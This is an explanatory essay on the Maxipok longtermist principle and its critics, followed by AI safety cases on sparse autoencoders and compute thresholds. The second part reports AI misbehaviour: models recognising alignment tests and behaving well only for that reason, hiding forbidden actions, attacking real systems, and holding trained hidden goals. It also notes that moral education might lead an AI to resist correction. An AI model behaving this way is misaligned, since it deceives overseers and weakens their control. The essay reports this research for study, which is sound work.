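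## Maxipok compared with its proposed replacements

Maxipok is easy to agree on, but that is a weak reason to follow it if its followers do much less good than they could. MacAskill and Assadi argue that they do, because people can improve the long-term future in many ways besides preventing existential catastrophes. Bostrom and the philosopher Nick Beckstead had already debated this in 2013.

### Beckstead's adjustment and Bostrom's reply

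Bostrom argued that because the future has enormous expected value, people should judge actions mainly by how much they reduce existential risk. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) accepted the premise but not the conclusion. He argued that the size of the future makes any lasting effect on it important, and that preventing a catastrophe is only one kind of lasting effect. The US Constitution, for example, could easily have been written differently but is now hard to change. Beckstead proposed instead that people judge actions mainly by how they change the course of civilization.

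He agreed that preventing extinction would be better than making the future a millionth better by improving social norms. But a bigger problem is not always a better one to work on. Suppose the good done by an extra dollar is proportional to a problem's importance divided by its current funding. If one problem is a fifth as important as another but gets a thirtieth of the funding, an extra dollar does six times as much good on the less important problem.

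Beckstead admitted that his version of the argument was less focused. People can list the largest existential risks and look for ways to reduce each one, but they can't easily do this for small trajectory changes, because there are too many and few are predictable. Nobody could have foreseen the lasting effects of Jesus's life. He therefore leaned towards broad measures such as better education, science and government, which might lead to many small, unplanned improvements. He accepted that their effect on the far future is very hard to estimate.

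In his reply, which Beckstead published with the post, Bostrom warned against making a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it. Someone who keeps doing this ends up with "do what is best" and achieves "perfect sterility". Beckstead's principle is more likely to be correct than Maxipok because it is weaker. It covers everything that Maxipok does, since preventing an existential catastrophe is itself a trajectory change, but it leaves its followers with more to work out.

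Bostrom also explained that the concept of existential risk is most useful if the likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. If they vary continuously, people need a more complicated calculation. He thought that extinction was close to all-or-nothing, and mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best possible course over time. But he accepted that a careful analysis should also include gradual differences in global values and coordination. So he already agreed that Maxipok leaves something out, and disagreed with Beckstead mostly about how much.

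### Dichotomy and its defences

MacAskill and Assadi turned Bostrom's condition into a premise they call Dichotomy. Under this premise, the difference human-originating life makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be close to either zero or some high value, whatever people do now.

To see why this would support Maxipok, suppose that every catastrophic future is worth between 0 and 0.02, and every other future is worth between 0.98 and 1. Moving one percentage point of probability from the middle of the low range to the middle of the high range gains 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098. Moving one point from the bottom of the high range to the top gains only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, about a fiftieth as much. Following Maxipok would therefore forgo very little value, as long as moving futures within the high range is not much easier than moving them into it. Moving every surviving civilization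 from the bottom of the high range to the top would do about as much good as reducing existential risk by two percentage points.

One defence of Dichotomy is that good civilizations converge, so any civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value will go on to achieve at least 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply with the example of an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. How good that world becomes depends on what the dictator wants, and the dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

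Forethought's full paper also considers an economic argument for convergence. Suppose a person who spends x on themselves and y on moral goods gets utility

U = f(x) + g(y),

where each extra unit of x adds less than the one before, but each unit of y always adds the same. If f(x) = ln x and g(y) = y/1,000, the person spends at most 1,000 units on themselves, because after that a unit adds more utility when it goes to moral goods. With a total of 1,000 units, they spend nothing on moral goods, but with a million they spend 99.9% on them. In a very rich future, even people who care only a little about morality would spend almost everything on it.

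However, people may have the same insatiable desire for things that are not good. Some may want to live as long as possible, collect star systems, or, out of sincere faith, build endless temples to their god. The argument shows that very rich people will mostly buy whatever they never tire of, which supports Dichotomy only if most of them want what is actually good. A commenter on the summary suggested that people who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, would pool their information and come to agree. That is plausible, but such people may not control most of the resources.

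Another defence is that value has a ceiling. Suppose the value of a future is the hyperbolic tangent of its total wellbeing, which rises steeply at first and then levels off towards 1. A total of 3 units gives a value of 0.995, and 30 units gives almost exactly 1, so ten times the wellbeing makes a future only about 0.5% better. This fits some common intuitions. Few people would give up a guaranteed future of a hundred billion free and happy people for a 99.9% risk of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better still.

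The ceiling has to be low enough for most surviving civilizations to come near it, but high enough that the world has not already reached it. Oddly, a ceiling also means that what people should do today can depend on how well ancient peoples or distant aliens lived, since their wellbeing counts towards the total.

The most serious problem is suffering. Even if goodness has a ceiling, ten times as much torment seems about ten times as bad, so badness apparently has no floor. According to the paper, humanity could reach roughly 10²² star systems. If a happy civilization in one of them is close to the ceiling, a future that fills all of them with suffering would be at least 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Humanity's survival would then be bad in expectation if the probability of such a future were more than 1 in 10²², and people who accepted this view would have reason to promote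 extinction. They could avoid this conclusion by giving badness a floor too, but they would then have to accept that more suffering hardly matters past some point.

The last defence is that the best use of resources is vastly better than almost any other. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If other good uses produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value as the best ones, a future without valorium is worth almost nothing by comparison.

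They warn against a bad argument for this view, which infers that almost every likely arrangement of matter is worthless from the fact that almost every possible arrangement is. The same kind of inference fails for cars, which General Motors reliably makes even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car.

The evidence is mixed on how common extremely intense experiences are. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived intensity of light, sound and weight rises roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, which suggests that extremes are less common.

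The paper also proposes a thought experiment in which people choose between ten years that are as good throughout as the best experiences of their lives, and three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years that are neither good nor bad. If the best possible experience were 2,000 times as good as the best they have had, the three days would be worth more than 16 years at the level of their best experiences. Most people would probably still choose the ten years, or at least hesitate. MacAskill and Assadi nonetheless remain agnostic, partly because evolution did not design humans for wellbeing, so other beings might have far better experiences.

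### Division of resources, uncertainty and lock-in

Even if only valorium has much value, some groups may produce it while others do not. If these groups divide space, the value of the future depends on the share that valorium producers control, which could be any size.

Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and the groups that would produce valorium can expect to control 30% of all resources. Raising their share to 31% is worth 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 of the best possible future. Raising the chance of avoiding catastrophe by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. Increasing these groups' share of resources by one percentage point is therefore worth as much as reducing existential risk by three points, though it may be much harder to achieve.

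The same commenter objected that if there are very many groups, the differences between them will average out. For example, if each of 10,000 equal groups independently has a 10% chance of producing valorium, valorium's total share will almost certainly be between 9% and 11%. But people may still be able to change that share. If better moral education raised each group's chance from 10% to 11%, the future would be about a tenth better in expectation. Averaging therefore supports Dichotomy only if nothing people do now can influence most of the groups at once.

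MacAskill and Assadi also argue that uncertainty counts against Dichotomy. Someone unsure whether futures cluster at two extremes should give some weight to outcomes in between. For example, a person who is 90% confident in Dichotomy might think that a reform would make surviving futures 5% better if Dichotomy is false, and no better if it is true. If the stakes are the same either way, the reform makes those futures 0.5% better in expectation. When catastrophe is unlikely, that is worth about as much as reducing existential risk by half a percentage point.

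They recognize that the stakes may depend on whether Dichotomy is true. If the best futures would be a thousand times as valuable under Dichotomy, even a small probability that it is true could dominate the calculation. They reply that there is no agreed way to compare value between moral theories, and that some methods lead to absurd results. Someone who gives extra weight to a theory on which the best uses of resources are 1,000 times as good as ordinary ones should also consider theories on which they are 100,000 or ten billion times as good. Unless the probabilities fall as fast as the stakes rise, the most extreme theories will always dominate, and the expected value of the best use of resources may not even be finite. This is a good reason not to rely on such comparisons, but it does not show that the stakes are equal.

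People could also defend Maxipok without Dichotomy, by arguing that the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would instead support the rule of maximizing the chance that a civilization of human origin survives. People following that rule would have little reason to work on AI alignment, because an AI that replaced humanity would probably continue such a civilization. So this argument does not justify Maxipok as most of its followers practise it.

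They also think that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself exactly, storing backups and checking that its goals had not changed. The distances between stars may also make a settled star system so easy to defend that the first division of space becomes permanent. Earlier events could decide who benefits. For example, a dictator might use ten years in power to secure another twenty, and gain AGI during that time.

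In an early 2026 comment, MacAskill put the probability of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars at under 1%. He put the probability of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of Earth-originating civilization at over 50%, and thought that cluelessness about the effects did not lower this enough to matter. These figures are not enough to compare Maxipok with a broader rule, because AI takeover belongs mostly in the second category and Maxipok's followers already work to prevent it. The comparison depends on how much of the 50% comes from changes too mild to be existential catastrophes, and whether anyone can influence those changes in a predictable direction.

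### The value of a strong world government

Forethought's paper gives a formula for separating these effects. The increase in expected value from an action x is

(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb),

where b is a baseline action, such as wasting the time or money. Px and Pb are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe with x and with the baseline. Kx and Kb are the expected values of the future in each case if there is no catastrophe, and a catastrophe counts as zero. The paper calls (Px − Pb)Kb the action's existential impact and Px(Kx − Kb) its trajectory impact.

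In their Strong World Government example, forming a world government removes a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but makes all future civilization 5% less valuable. If Kb is 1, then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1 and Kx is 0.95. The government's existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01 and its trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, for a total of −0.04. Someone who looked only at existential risk would support the government, even though it makes the future worse in expectation.

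The answer depends on the size of the lasting loss. If the loss is 0.5% instead of 5%, the total is 0.01 − 0.005 = +0.005, and the world should form the government. The two options are equally good at a loss of 1%. People facing this choice would have to judge whether centuries of authoritarian control would reduce the value of all future civilization by more than 1%.

Whether Maxipok's followers would accept the government also depends on how the loss comes about. Suppose the government has a 95% chance of doing no lasting harm and a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny that destroys nearly all of the future's value. The expected value is still about 0.95. But the tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, so Px is now 0.95, and the existential impact is (0.95 − 0.99) × 1 = −0.04. Maxipok's followers would therefore reject this government. The hypothetical case counts against Maxipok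 only because the loss is certain and mild. An actual world government could cause a mild loss and also risk becoming a permanent tyranny.

### A precise claim that users do not need

To test Maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi replace Bostrom's rule of thumb with the precise claim that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is close to near-best on existential impact. For example, the claim might require any action with at least 90% of the greatest possible overall impact to have at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

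Suppose there are just two actions.

| Action | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Overall impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The precise claim is false here because B ties with A for best overall but has only a fifth of A's existential impact. Yet someone who follows Maxipok chooses A, which is as good as any other option. So the claim can be false even when following Maxipok loses no value.

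The numbers for existential impact also depend partly on a convention. Suppose an action raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 20% to 60% and doubles the value of surviving futures from 1 to 2. Its overall impact is 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1. By the paper's formula, 0.4 of this is existential impact and 0.6 is trajectory impact. But one could equally well value the extra chance of survival at 2 instead of 1, which gives 0.8 existential impact and 0.2 trajectory impact. The convention doesn't affect which action is best, but it can affect whether the precise claim is true.

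People who use Maxipok rely on the converse claim, that the best action for reducing existential risk is also near-best overall. Strong World Government is a counterexample, because forming the government is best for reducing existential risk but worse overall than doing nothing. It therefore matters more to the argument against Maxipok than the refutation of the precise version does. Still, a single case shows only that the converse sometimes fails, and a rule of thumb can be worth using even if it has exceptions.

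Cotton-Barratt made a similar complaint, saying that calling Maxipok false is a "type error". He regards Maxipok as a heuristic, which is neither true nor false, and thinks people should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics they might reasonably use. "Strong Maxipok" can be false, because it is the claim that nearly everyone who wants to do good impartially should adopt Maxipok as their guiding principle. Cotton-Barratt has argued against this claim himself, because other heuristics may be more effective. He acknowledged that the full paper openly replaces Bostrom's principle with a more precise one, but doubted he would have accepted the precise version even when he broadly believed in Maxipok.

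A defender of the paper could answer that many longtermists have treated reducing existential risk as their only priority, and that it is fair to criticize a view people hold. Cotton-Barratt largely agrees, since he thinks Bostrom sometimes wrote in support of strong Maxipok and others have invoked it too. This justifies criticizing strong Maxipok, but does not show whether another heuristic would do better.

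Cotton-Barratt also suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy. He suspects that most lock-ins that predictably move the world away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. Such lock-ins would be existential catastrophes, so preventing them is already part of following Maxipok. He accepts exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilization that uses its half well and one that does not.

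If he is right, lock-ins that reduce the future's value by exactly 5% are unusual, and Maxipok could still guide many decisions well. But he offers this as an intuition, and the division of space may be a very large exception. The weaker premise also concerns lock-ins that make things worse, so it gives less reason to ignore opportunities to make a good future better.

### What people would do instead

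Similar doubts came up on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025, before the paper appeared. During *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), users debated whether, on the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of extinction than to increase the value of futures where humanity survives. They could place themselves on a scale from "strong disagree" to "strong agree", according to *Announcing*, the organisers' introduction.

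Their votes are hard to interpret as for or against Maxipok, because someone could follow Maxipok while working to improve futures in which humanity survives, for example by preventing permanent tyranny. One voter in the *Discussion thread* called the question not very useful for guiding action, since much work affects both the chance of survival and how good the future is if we survive. The same voter thought that reducing existential risk from AI was almost entirely about improving the futures in which "we" survive. The user jackva saw no clear benefit in settling the question, because few interventions predictably affect one without the other (*jackva's quick takes*). A contributor to *Existential Choices Debate Week* noticed that people kept asking what they could do to make the future better.

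A broader rule will do better than Maxipok only if people can estimate trajectory impact well enough. Suppose a foundation funds one of ten projects. Each project's existential impact and trajectory impact are independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The foundation knows each project's existential impact exactly, but its estimates of trajectory impact have errors with a standard deviation of 2.

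| How the foundation chooses | Average overall impact of its choice |
|---|---|
| By existential impact alone | 1.54 |
| By both, if it knew both exactly | 2.18 |
| By both, taking its estimates at face value | 1.26 |
| By both, shrinking its estimates of trajectory impact by four fifths | 1.69 |

Half of the variation in overall impact comes from trajectory impact, so ignoring it is suboptimal. But the foundation does even worse by taking its estimates of trajectory impact at face value if their errors have a standard deviation above about 1.4. If its estimates of existential impact also have errors, with a standard deviation of 1, this threshold rises to about 2.2, because ignoring trajectory impact then gives worse results too. The best method is to shrink the uncertain estimates, as Smith and Winkler recommend.

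To apply MacAskill and Assadi's 0.1% test for "grand challenges", people must estimate how much the decisions around an event could affect the future. If the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe is 80%, an event passes when those decisions could change that chance by 0.08 percentage points or change the value of surviving futures by 0.1%. MacAskill and Assadi's examples include the rights of digital beings and the governance of space.

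Suppose that five of 100 candidate events are worth 1% and the other 95 are worth 0.01%. If estimates are too high by a factor of ten or more in 16% of cases, and too low by the same factor in another 16%, then about four of the five important events will pass the test, along with about 15 of the others, so most of the events that pass will not belong on the list. Estimates of extinction risk can be just as inaccurate, but Maxipok's followers have a narrower range of candidates.

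The 0.1% test also measures how important an event is, not how much anyone can influence it. If a donor can influence a 10% event by one part in a million and a 0.2% event by one part in a thousand, the donor does 20 times as much good by working on the smaller one. The test can therefore help donors list topics to investigate, but they need another criterion to choose between them.

The proposed principle about lock-ins leads to more specific advice, such as making countries reauthorise major treaties periodically. A negotiator can easily tell whether a treaty has a clause requiring this. The main danger is losing good agreements along with bad ones. If a treaty against engineered pathogens had a 90% chance of renewal every ten years, it would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten renewals.

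Improving a lock-in is harder than postponing one, because people have to know which outcome is better. MacAskill and Assadi suggest promoting better moral worldviews and putting humble, morally motivated people in charge of designing lasting institutions. But nearly everyone thinks their own worldview is better than others, and ambitious people can pretend to be humble. People who followed this advice could easily help lock in their own mistakes.

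Distributing power over AI among several countries and companies is easier to recognise and guards against one group's mistakes, but it may increase existential risk. If each of ten independent developers had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be almost 10%. Whether the added risk is worth accepting depends on how likely a single developer would be to abuse its power, so applying the principle still requires comparing existential and trajectory impact.

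The second target that *Beyond Maxipok* adds to Maxipok is a good process of reflection, or "good reflective governance". Cotton-Barratt applied this idea to AI in *AI strategy given the need for good reflection*. His suggestions include AI systems that learn people's preferences and negotiate for them, and highly truthful systems that could confirm facts without revealing confidential information. He would also prefer to hand decisions over to AI slowly, after many people have become better at thinking and cooperating.

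Developers can identify these projects and test whether they work, for example by checking a system's truthfulness on questions with known answers. It is much less certain that the projects will lead to good reflection. Better negotiation tools would also help people planning to seize power together, and a dictator could reflect carefully and still miss what matters.

Cotton-Barratt is more hesitant about another of his ideas, giving AI systems a moral education in case they escape human control. This might lead a system that ended up in charge to work out what was right. But it might also give the system moral reasons to resist correction, making it harder to control. He had considered the idea for a couple of years without deciding whether it was good.

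A smaller change would deal with Strong World Government without requiring people to estimate every project's trajectory impact. People could follow Maxipok, except that before supporting a measure that would be hard to reverse, they would compare the lasting harm it would do with the risk it removes. By the paper's formula, they should reject the measure if it would destroy more than (Px − Pb)/Px of the value in surviving futures. For example, they should reject a measure that raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80% (Pb) to 82% (Px) if it would make those futures more than about 2.4% worse.

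People would still misjudge the downsides, but they would have to estimate them only for measures that are hard to reverse. This exception would not help them find neglected ways to improve the future, which is the other half of MacAskill and Assadi's complaint. To do that, they could set aside part of their budget for specific proposals, such as reauthorisation clauses and truthful AI, and increase that share if the first projects go well.

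## Two cases from AI safety: sparse autoencoders and compute thresholds

Unlike followers of Maxipok, researchers who study the inside of AI models can compare two methods by giving them the same task and seeing which scores higher. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders, a method it had spent much of 2024 on, against a much simpler one, and the simpler one scored higher. There is no such result for compute thresholds, which single out AI models for scrutiny by how much computation went into training them. These thresholds clearly miss some capable models, but people disagree about what to use instead.

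### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

At each of its layers, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma 2 9B, the Google model that the DeepMind team studied, the list has 3,584 numbers. A single number often has no clear meaning. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts represents unrelated ones with the same neurons.

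A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo this packing. It converts the activations x into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the activations from f. Training minimizes, in one common version,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of non-zero entries in f),

where x̂ is the rebuilt list and λ sets how much each extra entry counts against the SAE. The entries of f are called latents. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one concept that people can recognise, such as a question mark or a request for medical advice. They do not have to say in advance which concepts to look for.

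Unlike an SAE, a linear probe is trained on prompts that researchers have labelled, for example as harmful or harmless. It learns a weight for each of the 3,584 activations, then scores a new prompt by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Probes take little compute, and researchers used them long before SAEs.

### The DeepMind test

SAEs are hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tested them on the practical task of detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful, including kinds of prompts absent from the training data. They reported the results in March 2025.

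The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on the unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that can use every activation may learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples that don't hold elsewhere. A probe limited to a few latents has less opportunity to do this and should have to rely on the concepts that matter.

The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 examples, checked them on 1,014 similar ones, and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (text designed to get a model to comply with a forbidden request) to some harmful prompts. They also wrote harmless prompts that look harmful, such as requests to count the words in a dangerous request. They left some of these types of prompt out of the training data, so a probe might, for example, be trained on word-counting prompts and then tested on one that asks for synonyms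 of the words in a dangerous request.

They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and just over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones.

Probes that used a single latent could not fit the training examples well. Probes that used about 20 latents fitted the training set and did well on similar prompts, but were distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

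The SAEs evidently discarded information that helps to recognise harmful intent, which seems to explain some of the gap. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations x̂ instead of the originals, its score fell by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts. On unfamiliar prompts it fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the SAEs trained on chat data.

The test identifies a better option and measures the margin, which puts it at the top of the ladder of claims. Anyone who has labelled examples and wants to detect harmful intent in Gemma's users should use the linear probe. They lose nothing by switching, because the probe also needs less compute.

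The SAE contributed to the linear probe's win, though, by helping the team clean the data. While preparing the data, the team noticed an SAE latent that seemed to respond to question marks and separated the two sets of prompts very well. Only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before they trained any probes. They were not sure they would have noticed the difference in questions without the SAE.

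### From one test to a research programme

Choosing a detector and choosing what to research are separate decisions. The DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority, but said its own results were "not enough to pivot on their own". It also relied on other groups' negative results.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with simple alternatives on a wide variety of datasets, and the SAE probes rarely did better. SAEs also seemed good at finding accidental patterns and mislabelled data, but simple methods could do that about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the researchers were repeatedly "tricked by promising results for SAEs" that disappeared once they compared SAEs with a strong enough method. Other groups had poor results using SAEs to steer models' behaviour or make them forget information.

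An example shows why the team gave so much weight to the whole set of results. Suppose SAEs would win 60% of fair tests if they were a major advance and 20% if they were not. Someone who starts with even odds should lower the probability of a major advance to 1 in 3 after SAEs lose one test, and to 1 in 17 after they lose four independent tests.

If all four tests share a feature that puts SAEs at a disadvantage, they are not independent, and the last three losses add little to the first.

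Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that the negative results do share such a feature, because they come from acting on known concepts rather than discovering unknown ones. The DeepMind researchers knew they were looking for harmful intent and had thousands of labelled examples. A probe makes full use of those labels, while an SAE learns its latents without them. But people who don't know which concepts a model has learned have no labels for them, so they can't train a probe to detect them.

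Some evidence suggests that SAEs help with discovery. In an auditing experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers, who did not know the goal, to find it. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights march 25*, a team with only ordinary access to the model failed. In a later comparison of eight auditing techniques, examining SAE latents and searching the training data were among the most effective. But the people comparing them already knew the answer, and searching the data by keyword works only for someone who knows which words to try.

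SAEs find only some of the features present, however. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An auditor can still use an SAE to look for hidden goals, since one real discovery may be enough to expose one, and other methods can confirm it. But the auditor could not use it to show that a model has no hidden goals, because it would probably miss most of the relevant features.

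The DeepMind team could not tell whether better SAEs would solve the problem. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, and then even a perfect SAE would perform worse than a probe. Or the SAEs may have failed to learn the relevant concepts, which future designs might fix. The team guessed that both explanations were partly right. It kept SAEs for exploring puzzling behaviour but moved most of its effort to other projects, such as studying how training changes a model and working with models trained to deceive.

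These alternatives were specific, but the team had not measured how much good they would do compared with more work on SAEs, so its decision was a judgement about where researchers' time would be most useful. The decision was reasonable because SAEs had attracted so much of the field's effort in the hope that they would transform interpretability. Someone who thinks a method is moderately useful can support a few people working on it without wanting it to dominate the field.

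### Judging research by useful tasks

In December 2025 the DeepMind team turned this experience into a general policy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers give up full reverse-engineering of neural networks as their main aim and work directly on problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence safe. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first and measuring progress on "proxy tasks", which are problems in today's models that resemble those expected in future models.

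In the main example, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly in the company's existing alignment tests, but partly because it had become better at recognising that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts, found a direction associated with this recognition, and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of the tests. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite years of work on them.

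The team thought it could have reached its conclusion about SAEs much sooner. In 2024 it had mainly measured how accurately SAEs rebuilt activations for a given number of active latents. It improved SAEs on this measure without learning what they were useful for. The artificial-data results show that an SAE can score well on this measure and still miss over nine tenths of the features.

Some researchers object that proxy tasks are unfair to more ambitious work. One reply, *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, suggests that a full understanding of models could provide guarantees, for example that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs. It argues that pragmatic work offers no comparable benefit and may only make existing strategies somewhat more effective. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* also criticizes judging the field by chosen metrics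 such as proxy tasks. A theory that is 80% complete might do no better on any task than one that is 20% complete, and few people could have predicted the uses of Newton's mechanics before he developed it.

But people can say the same of any unsuccessful research programme. Someone who rejects performance on useful tasks as evidence has to propose another test that the programme could fail, such as predicting what a model will do when researchers alter one of its parts. The DeepMind team counts such predictions as proxy tasks, so the two sides disagree less than it first seems. The team also accepts that reverse-engineering is "one bet among several", and denies only that the next researcher would do the most good by working on it.

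Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that the team had long concentrated on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them down into interpretable components, but had shifted substantially over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

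Its main reasons were that people needed to know why models had misbehaved in serious ways, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and that models were doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading a model's written reasoning might soon reveal less. Neither reason had much to do with tests in which SAEs had been outperformed.

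The company has not abandoned SAEs. In June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, still described them as a valuable tool and tested a new variant. But other methods can now also find things researchers did not know to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. Like SAEs, these autoencoders need no labels. The researchers used them to show that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Because the training does not directly reward true descriptions, they checked important findings with other methods. Another recent tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde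 and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it in October.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejects the original reason for using SAEs. He argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and that the tangled neurons in the old image model came mostly from flaws in its design. With ordinary improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer become easy to interpret. If the same is true of language models, researchers can study those models' neurons directly. He calls this a working hypothesis. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring Goodfire or working with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. So the ambitious programme may survive even if SAEs are the wrong way to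 pursue it.

### Why laws count operations

A regulator who wants to examine the most dangerous AI models needs a way to identify them. Several governments have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same figure. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵.

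The attraction of compute is that developers can calculate it before they start. The usual approximation for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) that are active for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just under California's threshold. Inspectors can check the figure against records of how many chips ran and for how long.

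Compute also separates large projects from small ones. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Performing 10²⁶ operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. A threshold at this level exempts universities and most start-ups without anyone having to examine their models.

Lawmakers use compute because models trained with more of it have usually been more capable, and because it is easy to check. A compute threshold is a decision procedure rather than a measure of danger, and its users should compare the harm from missing some models with the effort of catching them another way.

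### Capable models below the threshold

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), these included models that set new performance records. Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms and argued that compute was no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do.

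backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figures include reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. Leaving out part of the training therefore cannot explain them. However, Kaplan said "most", and the commenter Vladimir Nesov noted in the same discussion that Anthropic's strongest models, in its Mythos and Fable series, may still have used more than 10²⁶. The disclosure therefore shows that the threshold misses models near the frontier, but not that it misses the most capable ones.

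The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss capable models if used on its own, as the Chinese site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it had recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company thinks it trains its models more efficiently.

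A fixed threshold becomes more lenient as algorithms improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. Matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations two years later. Lowering the threshold tenfold would therefore offset only about two years of progress. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, which would shorten that period.

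Lowering the threshold also catches more harmless models. Suppose 100 new models appear in a year and ten of them deserve scrutiny. Six models exceed the higher threshold, including four of those ten, and 30 exceed the lower one, including nine of the ten. The lower threshold therefore requires 24 more assessments and catches five more models that deserve scrutiny, so it is worth adopting if missing one such model does more harm than carrying out about five assessments. Missing a model that could help someone attack a power grid would clearly do more harm than that.

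### The alternatives

Critics of compute thresholds have named several possible successors. They differ most in when a regulator could use them.

| What triggers scrutiny | When it is available | Cost of applying it | Likely mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Low | Misses efficiently trained models |
| Pretraining loss | During training | Low, once developers agree on a test text | Misses gains from later training |
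| Capability tests | Once a model exists | High, and tests need frequent replacement | Misses abilities that testers fail to draw out |
| Revenue or spending | Before training | Low | Misses small or new developers |
| Measures of AI research inside a company | Continuously | High, since inspectors need inside access | Depends on what the company counts and reveals |

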